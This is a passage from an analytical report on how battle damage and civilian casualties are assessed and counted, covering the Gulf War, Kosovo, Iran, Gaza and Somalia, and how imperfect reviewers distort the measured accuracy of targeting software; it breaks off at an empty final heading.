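GAO also published a range of 41 to 60 percent, which people often compare with the official 80. The comparison is misleading. F-117s dropped no bombs on about a quarter of their 2,271 planned strikes, mostly because of bad weather. GAO multiplied the 75 percent chance of dropping a bomb by the hit rate:

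0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 0.41, and 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

GAO's lower range is the chance that a planned strike hit its target, whereas the 80 percent is a share of the bombs dropped. GAO's covering letter confuses the two by calling the lower range a "bomb hit rate" and comparing it with the 80 percent. The Department of Defense made the same mistake, to its own disadvantage, when it conceded that 80 percent was exaggerated and then said that two in five of the bombs delivered were on target.

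The Spokesman-Review reported that Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, called the GAO review simplistic because the most advanced weapons had faced the toughest defences. This is a fair objection to comparing one aircraft with another, but it does not address the missing evidence for the 535 hits.

Air Force analysts were more sceptical of other crews' claims. When video was inconclusive, they credited A-10 pilots with one tank for every three claimed, and F-111F pilots with one for every two. Such discounts may make the total more accurate, but analysts cannot use them to tell which claims were false.

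The Gulf War also shows how a success rate can leave out targets that planners had not identified. According to wartime assessments, the coalition destroyed 16 of 21 Iraqi nuclear, biological and chemical sites, or 76 percent. UN inspectors later inspected more than 60 locations for chemical weapons. They found evidence at only three sites that chemical or biological weapons had been present during the bombing. One of the three, Khamisiyah, had not been on the planners' list of such targets, so even a perfect assessment of the 21 sites would have missed it.

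### Serbian armour in Kosovo

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days to stop their campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. Estimates of how many tanks and self-propelled guns NATO hit fell as people checked them.

| Source | Number | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| NATO pilots | 181 | Claimed hits on tanks |
| US Joint Chiefs of Staff, June 1999 | 120 | Not specified |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | Successful strikes, each supported by at least two sources |
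| NATO, September 1999 | 26 | Destroyed vehicles found on the ground |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | Destroyed tanks found on the ground |

The pilots' figure comes from Newsweek's letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A British minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, explains the last two rows. The 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, so Newsweek's 14 and NATO's 26 are compatible. The dispute is over the other 67 vehicles in NATO's count of 93.

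NATO's assessors, led by Brigadier General John Corley, reviewed almost 2,000 pilot reports and visited 429 locations. They accepted a strike if two kinds of evidence confirmed that an aircraft had dropped weapons on what looked like a valid target. The evidence could be a mission report, cockpit video, before-and-after images, an informant, an interview with the airman directing the attack or a finding on the ground. Between a third and a half of the claims failed this test. But a claim could pass with no physical evidence, and the two kinds of evidence were not always independent, since a pilot and the airman directing him might both have seen the same flash. The test also didn't establish whether the vehicle was beyond repair.

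Corley said the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged equipment. A separate team of 30 specialists, sent to study the effects of NATO's weapons, visited almost every site in the mission reports. It found few wrecks and no drag marks. It found no destroyed equipment around Mount Pastrik, where B-52s had bombed and a pilot had described "quite a few" destroyed vehicles.

*Disjointed War* sides mostly with the specialists. The Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters, were under constant threat from the air, and had little reason to risk lives for scrap. The units that left Kosovo also seemed to have plenty of undamaged equipment. But a tank with a broken track could have driven away after a repair, so the absence of a wreck does not prove that the bomb missed.

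Another check was the inventory that Yugoslavia declared each year under an arms control agreement. The declared number of tanks fell from 1,025 to 1,016, a loss of nine, but NATO had found 14 destroyed tanks. Yugoslavia must have replaced some tanks or misreported its holdings, so the inventory is too unreliable to settle a dispute over a few dozen vehicles.

The argument became bitter when Newsweek obtained findings from the specialist team and alleged a cover-up. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reports that the findings listed 58 accurate strikes, where NATO had confirmed 744. The Air Force's defenders replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* that Newsweek had a working draft from one part of a study of munitions. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, another defence in the same magazine, called NATO's method conservative and said it had excluded about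 60 more tanks that pilots had probably hit. The evidence supports counting 26 vehicles as destroyed and an unknown number as damaged, but it does not support counting all 93 as destroyed or the allegation of a cover-up.

### Iran's nuclear sites

The dispute over Kosovo came after inspectors had walked the ground, but international inspectors have not returned to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. President Trump said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the main enrichment sites. Days later, the press learned of an early report by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the US Department of Defense, which suggested that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). Trump called the report inconclusive, according to Michigan Public's *Trump says early report on damage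 to Iran's nuclear program was inconclusive* (2025). The Times of Israel's *Israel believes Iranian program set back 'several years'* described an Israeli view much closer to Trump's.

The DIA used a preliminary damage assessment by US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the region, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence report says strikes on Iran did not destroy two nuclear sites* (2025).

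There was less disagreement about the visible damage. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, reported severe damage and destruction at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The DIA accepted that entrances had caved in but thought that some centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were intact and that the lower structures at Fordow and Isfahan still worked. Satellite photographs of a blocked tunnel cannot show whether the centrifuges beyond it are still running. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the American think tank CSIS, presents both assessments.

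It was even harder to judge how long the strikes delayed Iran's whole programme. The DIA believed that Iran had moved much of its highly enriched uranium before the attack, while Israeli officials believed it was still there, under rubble. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that the uranium's location hardly mattered because the strikes had destroyed the plant that turns uranium gas into the metal for a bomb. An estimate that the delay was "months" or "years" is also a forecast of what Iran will choose to rebuild, so even a full inspection the next morning could not have confirmed it.

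The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had planned to visit a newly declared Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. By November 2026 it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report of 13 November covered in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Reuters described Iran's other enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over access, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

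The 2025 claims have become harder to check because nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* noted. Inspectors who entered a site hit in both wars would find the combined damage, along with any repairs Iran made in between, and might not be able to tell which war caused which damage.

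### Missiles in the 2026 war

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the 2026 war had crushed Iran's missile programme, but American intelligence estimated in November that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its prewar stock. The Israeli news site ynet reported the estimate, citing The Wall Street Journal, and quoted an Israeli official who warned that Iran was rearming (Ben Ari, 2026).

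The estimate casts doubt on claims of near-total destruction, but it does not show how many missiles the strikes destroyed. That number is the prewar stock, plus the missiles Iran has since built or bought, minus those it fired and those it has left. Suppose Iran began with 3,000 missiles, fired 1,000 and now has 1,500. The strikes destroyed 500 if Iran built none during that time, but 1,000 if it built 500, so any error in estimating production causes an equal error in estimating how many missiles the strikes destroyed.

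The side under attack can often assess the damage more reliably than the attacker because it can inspect the sites. In September 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at American bases (Associated Press, *The Pentagon admits that Iranian strikes damaged and destroyed hundreds of buildings*, 2026). Iran can also inspect its tunnels and missile stores, but it has strong reasons to keep the results secret.

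### When damage assessment works

*BDA* (Ehlers, 2005), a doctoral dissertation by a US Air Force officer, defends damage assessment. In Ehlers' account, British analysts learned from failures early in the Second World War. By 1944, Allied analysts with better cameras, fast reconnaissance aircraft and specialist staff were accurate enough to guide the bombing of railways and oil plants. Teams on the ground later checked their work. Ehlers also argues that bombing was decisive, a claim many historians would qualify. Still, an inexact estimate can be good enough for choosing the next target.

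Damage to railway yards, refineries and bridges is easier to assess than damage to tanks, because these targets are large and can be photographed again in the same place a week later. NATO brought down all three Danube bridges at Novi Sad in 1999, and anyone on the riverbank could confirm it. A tank can drive away, or two pilots can each report destroying the same one.

Even with poor records, an auditor can estimate a range for the number of successes by counting only the well-documented ones for the lower limit and every claim for the upper one. GAO used this method to get its range of 55 to 80 percent for the F-117. The limits hold only if the documented successes are real and the list of claims is complete. In Kosovo, adding the 60 "probable" tanks would raise the upper limit from 93 vehicles to 153.

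Inspection can then narrow the range or correct the list, as it did in Iraq. It works best when done soon after the strike by people who did not carry out the strike and who know what the attacker claimed at each location.

### The people inside

An accurate damage report on a building may contain nothing about its occupants. Images of the school struck at Minab, Iran, in 2026 could show damage to its walls and roof but not who was inside. In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly skipped damage assessment after strikes on junior militants, so it may not have checked whether the intended target was dead.

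NATO's attack on the Grdelica railway bridge in 1999 killed 20 train passengers. Analysts could have described the damage to the bridge accurately without recording any of the deaths. That May, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Photographs of the wreckage could show that the bombs had hit the building, but not whether it was a lawful target.

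## How are civilian deaths estimated before a strike and counted afterwards?

The law of war forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Armed forces therefore have to consider who is in or near a target before a strike, and they forecast civilian casualties, which include both the dead and the injured. Afterwards, the attacker, journalists or researchers may try to count these casualties.

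### The American forecast

The rules for the American forecast are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). In a later version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) give planners five basic questions. Have they positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method of attack do less harm and still accomplish the mission? How many civilian casualties do they expect? Would the harm be excessive, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

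Planners also consult a list of places that forces should not normally strike. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. Homes, markets, power stations and police stations are in a less sensitive category. A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. The list can be out of date, so a clinic that moved into a block of flats a month ago may still be listed as housing.

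The analysis has five levels. Planners start with a simple check of what is near the target and calculate the weapon's effects in more detail if anything civilian is at risk. The type of building matters because concrete stops fragments that would pass through a tent. At the last level, planners estimate casualties with a table of how many people usually occupy each type of building at different times of day.

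In an invented example, a bomb aimed at a warehouse would also damage 1,000 square metres of a neighbouring block of flats. If the table gives three people per 100 square metres at night, planners expect 30 people there. If they assume the blast would kill or injure half of them, they forecast 15 casualties. The forecast depends heavily on occupancy. If refugee families have moved in and 90 people are sleeping there, there would be 45 casualties if the blast killed or injured half of them.

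Until 2018, American doctrine included a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian casualties above which a commander needed a more senior officer's approval. Defense Daily quotes Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who considers such limits critical because they force officers to discuss how much harm is acceptable. But the limit applies to the forecast, so with a cut-off of 20, the strike beside the flats would not need a senior officer's approval, even with 90 people inside.

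The estimate made before a strike leaves out people whose presence planners could not have predicted, such as a driver who happens to pass during the strike. It assumes the weapon works and lands where the crew aimed it, and it does not account for explosives stored in the target that also blow up. It also excludes people who die weeks later because the strike cut off a hospital's water.

The forecast also assumes that the target has been identified correctly. If planners believe that four men loading a truck are fighters, they may forecast no civilian deaths. If the men are farmers, the strike kills four civilians, even though the weapon worked as the planners calculated.

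According to Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, the American procedures come mainly from wars against insurgents. Many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength, because there would be more strikes and less time, and the enemy could disrupt the surveillance that the forecasts depend on.

### Counting phones in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly often estimated how many people were in a building without watching it. Human Rights Watch describes a monitoring system that divides the territory into 620 blocks and locates phones by the towers they can connect to. Journalists reported in October 2023 that the system was tracking more than a million phones. Israeli officers told them that the resulting map influenced what the army did in each area and which weapons it used.

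The step from a block to a single building is simple arithmetic, according to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*. Officers compared phone and Wi-Fi use in the block with its prewar level to estimate the share of residents who were still there. They then assumed that people had left every building in the block at the same rate:

expected occupants = prewar residents of the building × (phone activity now / phone activity before the war).

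If half the block had left, officers expected five people in a house that used to have ten.

Small children's lack of phones doesn't distort the ratio if the same mix of people leaves and stays. The ratio is distorted if people with phones leave while grandparents without them stay, or if those who stay cannot charge their phones. Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, whose only power station then ran out of fuel, and the war badly damaged the phone network. If 600 people remain in a block but half of their phones are dead, the system's estimate will be only about 300.

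The prewar figures may also be wrong. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data for all 620 blocks in the source code of the army's evacuation website, where the army had apparently published it by mistake. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for, but the data resembled the system journalists had described.

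A correct total for a block can still produce a badly wrong estimate for one house. Suppose a block of 300 houses had ten residents in each, and 80 percent of those 3,000 people have left. The system correctly reports that 600 remain, so officers expect two people in every house. But most of those who stayed have crowded into the few houses that still have water.

| Number of houses | People actually in each | Forecast for each | Error per house |
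|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 0 | 2 | 2 too many |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 20 | 24 | 2 | 22 too few |

The forecasts total 440 people too many for the empty houses and 440 too few for the crowded ones, so the average error is zero. But the 20 crowded houses hold 480 of the block's 600 people, and a strike on any one of them will hit 24 people when the forecast was two.

An army that strikes a house because a wanted man is at home is choosing only from occupied houses. The 80 occupied houses in this block hold an average of 7.5 people each, nearly four times the forecast. A method that is accurate on average across all houses will therefore tend to underestimate the number of people in the houses an army bombs.

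Statistical estimates can still be better than conventional intelligence. Just Security gives the example of German tank production in the Second World War. Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured and damaged tanks to estimate that Germany made 246 a month, while intelligence reports put the figure at 1,400. German records later showed the actual figure was 245. But the mathematicians were estimating a total, like the 600 people in the block, rather than the number of tanks in one shed. The Allies could also check their estimate against the records after the war.

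The Israeli army rarely tried to count the civilians its strikes had killed, so its officers could not learn how accurate the phone method was. American and Israeli officials had reportedly warned that it was inherently inaccurate. Just Security argues that using the method without further checks broke the duty to take feasible precautions, since Israel could put almost any building in Gaza under surveillance within minutes. It accepts that a rough estimate may have been better than none for many strikes early in the war, but does not accept relying on one as a general policy.

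### Where allegations drop out

If a missile kills a farmer's wife and child in southern Somalia, their deaths enter the official American count only after the military receives an allegation and upholds it on review.

Someone has to report a civilian death before it can be counted. US Africa Command acted on six reports of civilian harm in 2025, two of them carried over from 2024, according to the Department of War's (formerly the Department of Defense's) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). Two of the six came from civil society groups through an online portal and four from open sources. The command carried out 124 strikes in 2025, up from ten in 2024, according to Army Times' *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026). Most of those strikes may have harmed no civilians, but a family without internet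 access, or one that fears the armed group governing its village, may never report a death.

Reviewers must then match the allegation to a strike. Relatives may know the day but not the coordinates, or may call the village by a name that is not on the military's map. The strike must also have been carried out by American forces, because the department's report leaves out harm from weapons that other forces operated.

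If there is a match, the reviewers look for evidence, often without leaving their base. For the three Yemen strikes in 2025 in which the department confirmed civilian deaths, the units involved interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the area was contested. They relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. Reviewers can therefore confirm deaths from a distance, at least after a strike as large and well publicised as the one on the port of Ras Isa, to which the department attributed 80 deaths. They can find much less online about a missile strike on a remote farm.

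The department's figures for Yemen also contain an unresolved discrepancy. Its table gives 68 killed and 47 injured for a strike near Saada on 28 April 2025, but the accompanying text reverses the two numbers. The published total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure, and if the text is correct, the total should be 132.

Reviewers count a death only if they also accept that the person was a civilian. The department does not count civilians who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. If analysts wrongly took a man for a fighter before the strike, reviewers who rely on the same intelligence are likely to repeat the mistake.

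Finally, the department confirms an incident only if it was "more likely than not" that American forces caused civilian casualties. This standard of proof can be hard to meet without evidence from the ground. If reviewers correctly judge each of ten allegations to be 40 percent likely, they will reject all ten, although about four are probably true. The standard is a reasonable way to decide whether to accept responsibility for one strike, but adding up the deaths in confirmed cases gives a poor estimate of how many civilians died.

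Three of the six reports from Somalia were still open when the department compiled its figures. Africa Command had rejected two others and confirmed one death from the sixth, apparently that of a teenage boy in a strike near El Burr on 1 April 2018. It had previously admitted that the strike killed a woman and a child. It reopened the case after civil society groups sent it information, then re-examined the footage with new methods and did more interviews. It added the boy's death to the count about seven years after the strike.

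### The survey near Mosul

A review that begins with allegations cannot find deaths that nobody reported. For *The Uncounted*, a 2017 investigation in The New York Times Magazine, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal started from the strike sites instead. They visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq soon after Islamic State lost control of them.

For their systematic sample, they chose the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, south of Mosul, and the Aden district in the east of the city. They tried to find every airstrike in these areas, whether or not anyone had alleged civilian deaths. They interviewed survivors and officials, examined bomb fragments and satellite images, and gave the coordinates and possible dates of 103 strikes to analysts at the American-led coalition's air base in Qatar.

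One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, 31 times the coalition's own rate. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157.

That ratio is not a reliable estimate for the whole air campaign. All three areas were inhabited, whereas many of the 14,000 strikes hit open country or front lines, where fewer civilians would have been at risk. Khan and Gopal also relied partly on neighbours to say who had belonged to Islamic State. But the choice of areas alone can't easily explain such a large difference, and the coalition had no comparable survey of its own.

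Khan later obtained the military's confidential assessments of 1,311 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, which The New York Times began to publish in December 2021. Reviewers had judged 216 of the reports credible, or about one in six. They had visited the site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. They often dismissed a report because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to establish whether civilians had been killed or injured.

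### Five deaths or more than ninety

By December 2025, US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths in their campaign in Somalia, which began in 2007. An independent count, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167, or 18 to 33 times as many.

Airwars collects local reports of civilian deaths and grades the evidence for each incident.

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths reported |
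|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The attacker accepted responsibility, or at least two credible sources reported harm and a strike nearby was likely or confirmed | 37 | 91–167 |
| Weak | A single source reported harm | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, or someone else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

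The estimate of 91 to 167 uses only the first row. Adding the weak reports would raise it to between 180 and 265. A stricter standard, like a higher classifier threshold, excludes more false reports but also more true ones.

Local reports can establish who died, where and when, and Airwars has the names of 90 victims. These reports are less reliable about who carried out the strike. In New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024), an analyst warned that Airwars was probably attributing some other forces' strikes to the United States. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of declared American strikes recorded by Airwars rose from 13 to 15, while the number of alleged ones rose from seven to 32. In 13 of the contested cases from 2023, no source directly implicated the United States. Airwars had inferred a possible American role because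 the Somali government mentioned "international partners", but Turkey was also supplying drones and may have carried out strikes.

Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, replied that the group includes doubtful cases so it can ask the military to clarify its role. In August 2024, Airwars added a category for unknown international forces. New America's warning is a serious problem for anyone using the totals to show that American strikes increased. It matters less for the estimate of 91 to 167 deaths, because most of the strikes New America questions were graded weak or contested.

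Uncertainty about who was a civilian could have a much larger effect. Airwars also lists between 3,192 and 4,877 militants reportedly killed. If 3 percent of the lower figure were civilians, that would add about 96 deaths and double the low end of the civilian estimate. The civilian estimate could also be too high, since relatives may describe a fighter as a farmer.

The two counts differed after US airstrikes near Jamaame, a town in southern Somalia, on 15 November 2025. Africa Command acknowledged the strikes but mentioned no civilian deaths. The Guardian (2026) found that at least 12 civilians had died, eight of them children, based on witness testimony, photographs, video and X-rays of shrapnel wounds. Somali ground troops also took part in the operation, so someone other than the Americans could in principle have caused some of the deaths, but witnesses described missiles from drones.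 Africa Command refused to say whom it had meant to hit, which was much harder for reporters to establish than who had died.

Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates for its strikes in May 2025. It continued to announce the strikes themselves, at least 104 of them in 2026 by the start of December (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Conclusions about whether harm changed after Project Maven arrived in Somalia, such as Shabibi's, therefore depend heavily on independent casualty counts.

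### Estimating the total in Gaza

When tens of thousands of people have died, researchers can estimate the total by surveying a sample of households instead of investigating each death. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers listed everyone who had lived in each household on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and asked what had happened to them.

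The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they questioned people from those places who had fled to the centre and south. The sample covered 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. After adjusting the sample to match Gaza's prewar population, Spagat and colleagues estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The Gaza Health Ministry had counted about 49,090 for the same period, 35 percent fewer.

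The confidence interval covers only sampling error. The estimate would also miss deaths in households with no survivors, because nobody could report them, and any deaths among the estimated 12,200 missing people, whom Spagat and colleagues treated as alive. Duplicate reports would make the estimate too high. Each death in the sample stands for about 190 in the population, so ten duplicates would add roughly 1,900 to the total.

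In June 2026, the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin challenged the Gaza Mortality Survey in a letter to the journal that published it. One interviewing team covered 8 percent of the sample but recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims*. GPS data suggested that teams had worked outside their assigned areas and mostly visited homes on main roads (Eyal, 2026, *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*). DellaPergola and Zlochin were also concerned that relatives separated by the war could have reported the same death twice. AlphaGalileo's press release *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* adds that some sampling areas overlapped.

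Spagat and colleagues had already examined the team with the most deaths. They attributed its results to where it worked, because three of its sites were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families and five were in heavily bombed areas. Without that team, the estimate falls to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100. That is a large change for one team to cause, but the whole interval is still above the ministry's count. The original estimate would match the ministry's figure only if about 136 of the 393 deaths were duplicates or otherwise wrong. Removing one team does not address the criticism that others also departed from the sampling plan.

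Another way to estimate the total is to compare lists of the dead. Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a list of online obituaries has 500, and 300 names appear on both. The hospital has recorded 300 of the 500 people with obituaries, or 60 percent. If it has recorded 60 percent of all the dead, the total is

600 / 0.6 = 1,000.

The two lists contain 800 different people, so about 200 are on neither.

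The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make someone more or less likely to be on the other. The estimate will be too low if prominent families get their dead onto both lists, which inflates the overlap, and too high if obituaries mostly name people whose bodies never reached a hospital. If researchers miss 50 of the 300 matches because of variant spellings, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

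Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated in a 2025 Lancet paper that 64,260 people had died from injuries by 30 June 2024. They used three lists of deaths, two from the ministry and one from obituaries on social media. Spagat and colleagues point out that using the ministry's lists limits the estimate's independence from the official figures. With three lists, researchers can allow for some kinds of dependence between them, but the estimate then varies with the statistical model. Across the plausible models, the intervals ran from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths.

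Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research made a third estimate in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*. Middle East Eye reports the figure as 78,318 deaths by the end of 2024.

| Method | Deaths up to | Estimate | Ministry's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping lists | 30 June 2024 | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | 37,877 |
| Max Planck model | End of 2024 | 78,318 | About 49,000 |
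| Household survey | 5 January 2025 | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) | 49,090 |
| Household survey without one team | 5 January 2025 | 64,100 (54,100–74,100) | 49,090 |

The evidence suggests that the ministry undercounted deaths rather than inflating the toll. The survey did not use the ministry's lists, so its rough agreement with the overlapping-list estimate supports this conclusion. The exact size of the undercount is less certain. In January 2026 an Israeli officer told the country's media that the ministry's figures were broadly accurate, though the army later said this did not reflect official data (Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims*). All these estimates stop before the fighting of 2025. By 6 October that year, the ministry's count had reached 67,160.

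The methods are much better at counting deaths than at establishing whether the dead were civilians or fighters. The household survey asked whether a death was violent, but not whether the person was a fighter. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56 percent of its estimated violent deaths. That figure is not the civilian share, because many of the men aged 18 to 64 were civilians and some people in the other groups may have fought. Separate evidence on the number of dead fighters, such as the Israeli intelligence database, is also incomplete.

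The survey also did not record where each person died. Even if the estimate of 75,200 deaths is exactly right, it cannot show how many people died in a particular house that the army had expected to contain two people.

### Testing a forecast against an incomplete count

According to Defense Daily, the US military says it regularly updates its forecasting method with analysis of past strikes. In describing the case for reform, Defense Daily reports that recalibration could correct the forecasts if they were systematically too low. But recalibration needs reliable counts from individual strikes, and an incomplete count can make the forecasts less accurate.

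Suppose staff forecast two civilian deaths for each of 100 strikes, or 200 in total, and the strikes kill 300. The forecasts are too low by a third. Reviewers confirm 40 deaths from five strikes and record zero for the other 95, mostly because nobody investigated them. The recorded average is 0.4 deaths per strike, so the forecasts look five times too high. If staff recalibrated their forecasts to match the records, they would forecast 0.4 deaths per strike when the true average is three.

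Using only the five confirmed strikes would cause the opposite error. They killed an average of eight civilians each, but reviewers learned of them because they killed civilians, so they are not typical of the 100. To avoid both errors, investigators would have to choose strikes without regard to whether anyone had complained, as Khan and Gopal did near Mosul, and find out how many civilians each one killed.

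## How far can unreliable labels distort a measured accuracy?

Suppose an army's reviewers check 400 people its software flagged as fighters, and they agree with the software in 360 cases. The army reports that the software is 90 percent accurate, but that figure measures agreement between the software and the reviewers. The figure that matters to the people flagged is precision, the share of them who really are fighters. The gap between agreement and precision depends on how often the reviewers wrongly confirm a flag and how often they wrongly reject one.

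### From agreement to precision

Let p be the true precision, s the chance that reviewers confirm a correct flag, and f the chance that they confirm a wrong one. Fighters make up a share p of the flagged people, and reviewers confirm a share s of them. The other 1 − p are not fighters, but reviewers confirm a share f of them anyway. The measured agreement, a, is the sum:

a = s × p + f × (1 − p).

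Solving for p gives

p = (a − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. They use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The table applies it to a measured agreement of 90 percent.

| What the reviewers do | s | f | True precision |
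|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Confirm every correct flag and 70% of wrong ones | 1 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Confirm 90% of correct flags and no wrong ones | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |
| Confirm every correct flag and 90% of wrong ones | 1 | 0.9 | 0% |

In the second row, about 267 of the 400 people are fighters, and the reviewers confirm all of them plus 93 of the 133 non-fighters, for a total of 360. In the third row, all 400 are fighters and the reviewers wrongly reject 40. In the last row, there are no fighters on the list. If nothing is known about the reviewers, 90 percent agreement is compatible with any precision from 0 to 100 percent. These values of s and f are illustrative, since no army is known to have published them for its target reviewers.

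The reviewers' two kinds of error pull in opposite directions. Wrongly confirmed flags raise the measured figure and wrongly rejected ones lower it, so

a − p = f × (1 − p) − (1 − s) × p.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work through the same problem for language models that grade other models' answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.3, the grader's errors cancel when true accuracy is 75 percent. Measured accuracy is too high below that point and too low above it. Lenient reviewers therefore inflate the measured accuracy of a bad targeting system more than that of a good one.

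The formula cannot estimate precision when s equals f. Reviewers who approve nine flags in ten, whether or not the flags are correct, will produce 90 percent agreement for any system. The formula can also give impossible results. If reviewers confirm 80 percent of correct flags and 10 percent of wrong ones, agreement must lie between 10 and 80 percent, and a measured agreement of 90 percent would give a precision of 114 percent. Edwards and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong or come from an unsuitable group.

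### Why more cases do not help

Checking 400 cases leaves some sampling error, because another 400 would give a slightly different result. For a measured 90 percent, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points either way. With 40,000 cases it shrinks to 0.3 points. But if the reviewers confirm 70 percent of wrong flags, the true precision is 67 percent. The larger study would report 90 percent, plus or minus 0.3, and still be wrong by 23 points.

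Correcting the figure also magnifies the sampling error, because the formula divides by s − f. With s at 1 and f at 0.7, a margin of error of 3 percentage points grows to about 10, so the 400 cases would put precision between 57 and 76 percent. Even this range assumes someone knows s and f exactly.

Edwards and colleagues give an example in which a corrected estimate depends on a single result from another study. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV. A separate study had compared the same kind of rapid test with a better one and found one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors reduces the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The corrected estimate would have been about 5.7 percent if the separate study had found no false positives, and negative if it had found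 two.

### Reviewers who see what the machine saw

Suppose a program flags a man because his phone often calls a known fighter. A reviewer sees the same calls and confirms the flag, not knowing that the man's brother uses the phone. The reviewer's agreement adds almost no information, because both judgments relied on the same misleading evidence.

Such shared errors make f much higher for flagged civilians than for civilians in general. Suppose the army tests its reviewers on files of randomly chosen civilians, and they mistake 10 percent for fighters. With s at 1 and f at 0.1, 90 percent agreement implies a precision of 89 percent. But the program flagged civilians because they resemble fighters on paper. If the reviewers mistake 70 percent of those for fighters, the same agreement implies a precision of only 67 percent. The formula is correct in both cases, but f has to be measured on flagged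 civilians.

Accuracy figures for medical tests have the same weakness. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) used simulations to compare two published methods of correcting a new test's measured accuracy for errors in the reference standard. The better method recovered the new test's true error rates when the test and the reference standard erred independently, but both methods failed when the two tended to err on the same patients.

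Reviewers with their own evidence also make mistakes. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In some, commanders had decided that the military gain outweighed the harm, but in the vast majority, people had missed signs that civilians were present or had mistaken civilians for combatants, often by linking intelligence to the wrong person or place. The analysis covers only incidents that harmed civilians, so it can't provide a general error rate, but an analyst labelling test data could easily make the same mistakes.

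Automation bias increases the distortion when reviewers can see the program's verdict. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on automated outputs even when other information contradicted them. A reviewer who approves every verdict will agree perfectly with any system, even an inaccurate one.

### The cases nobody checks

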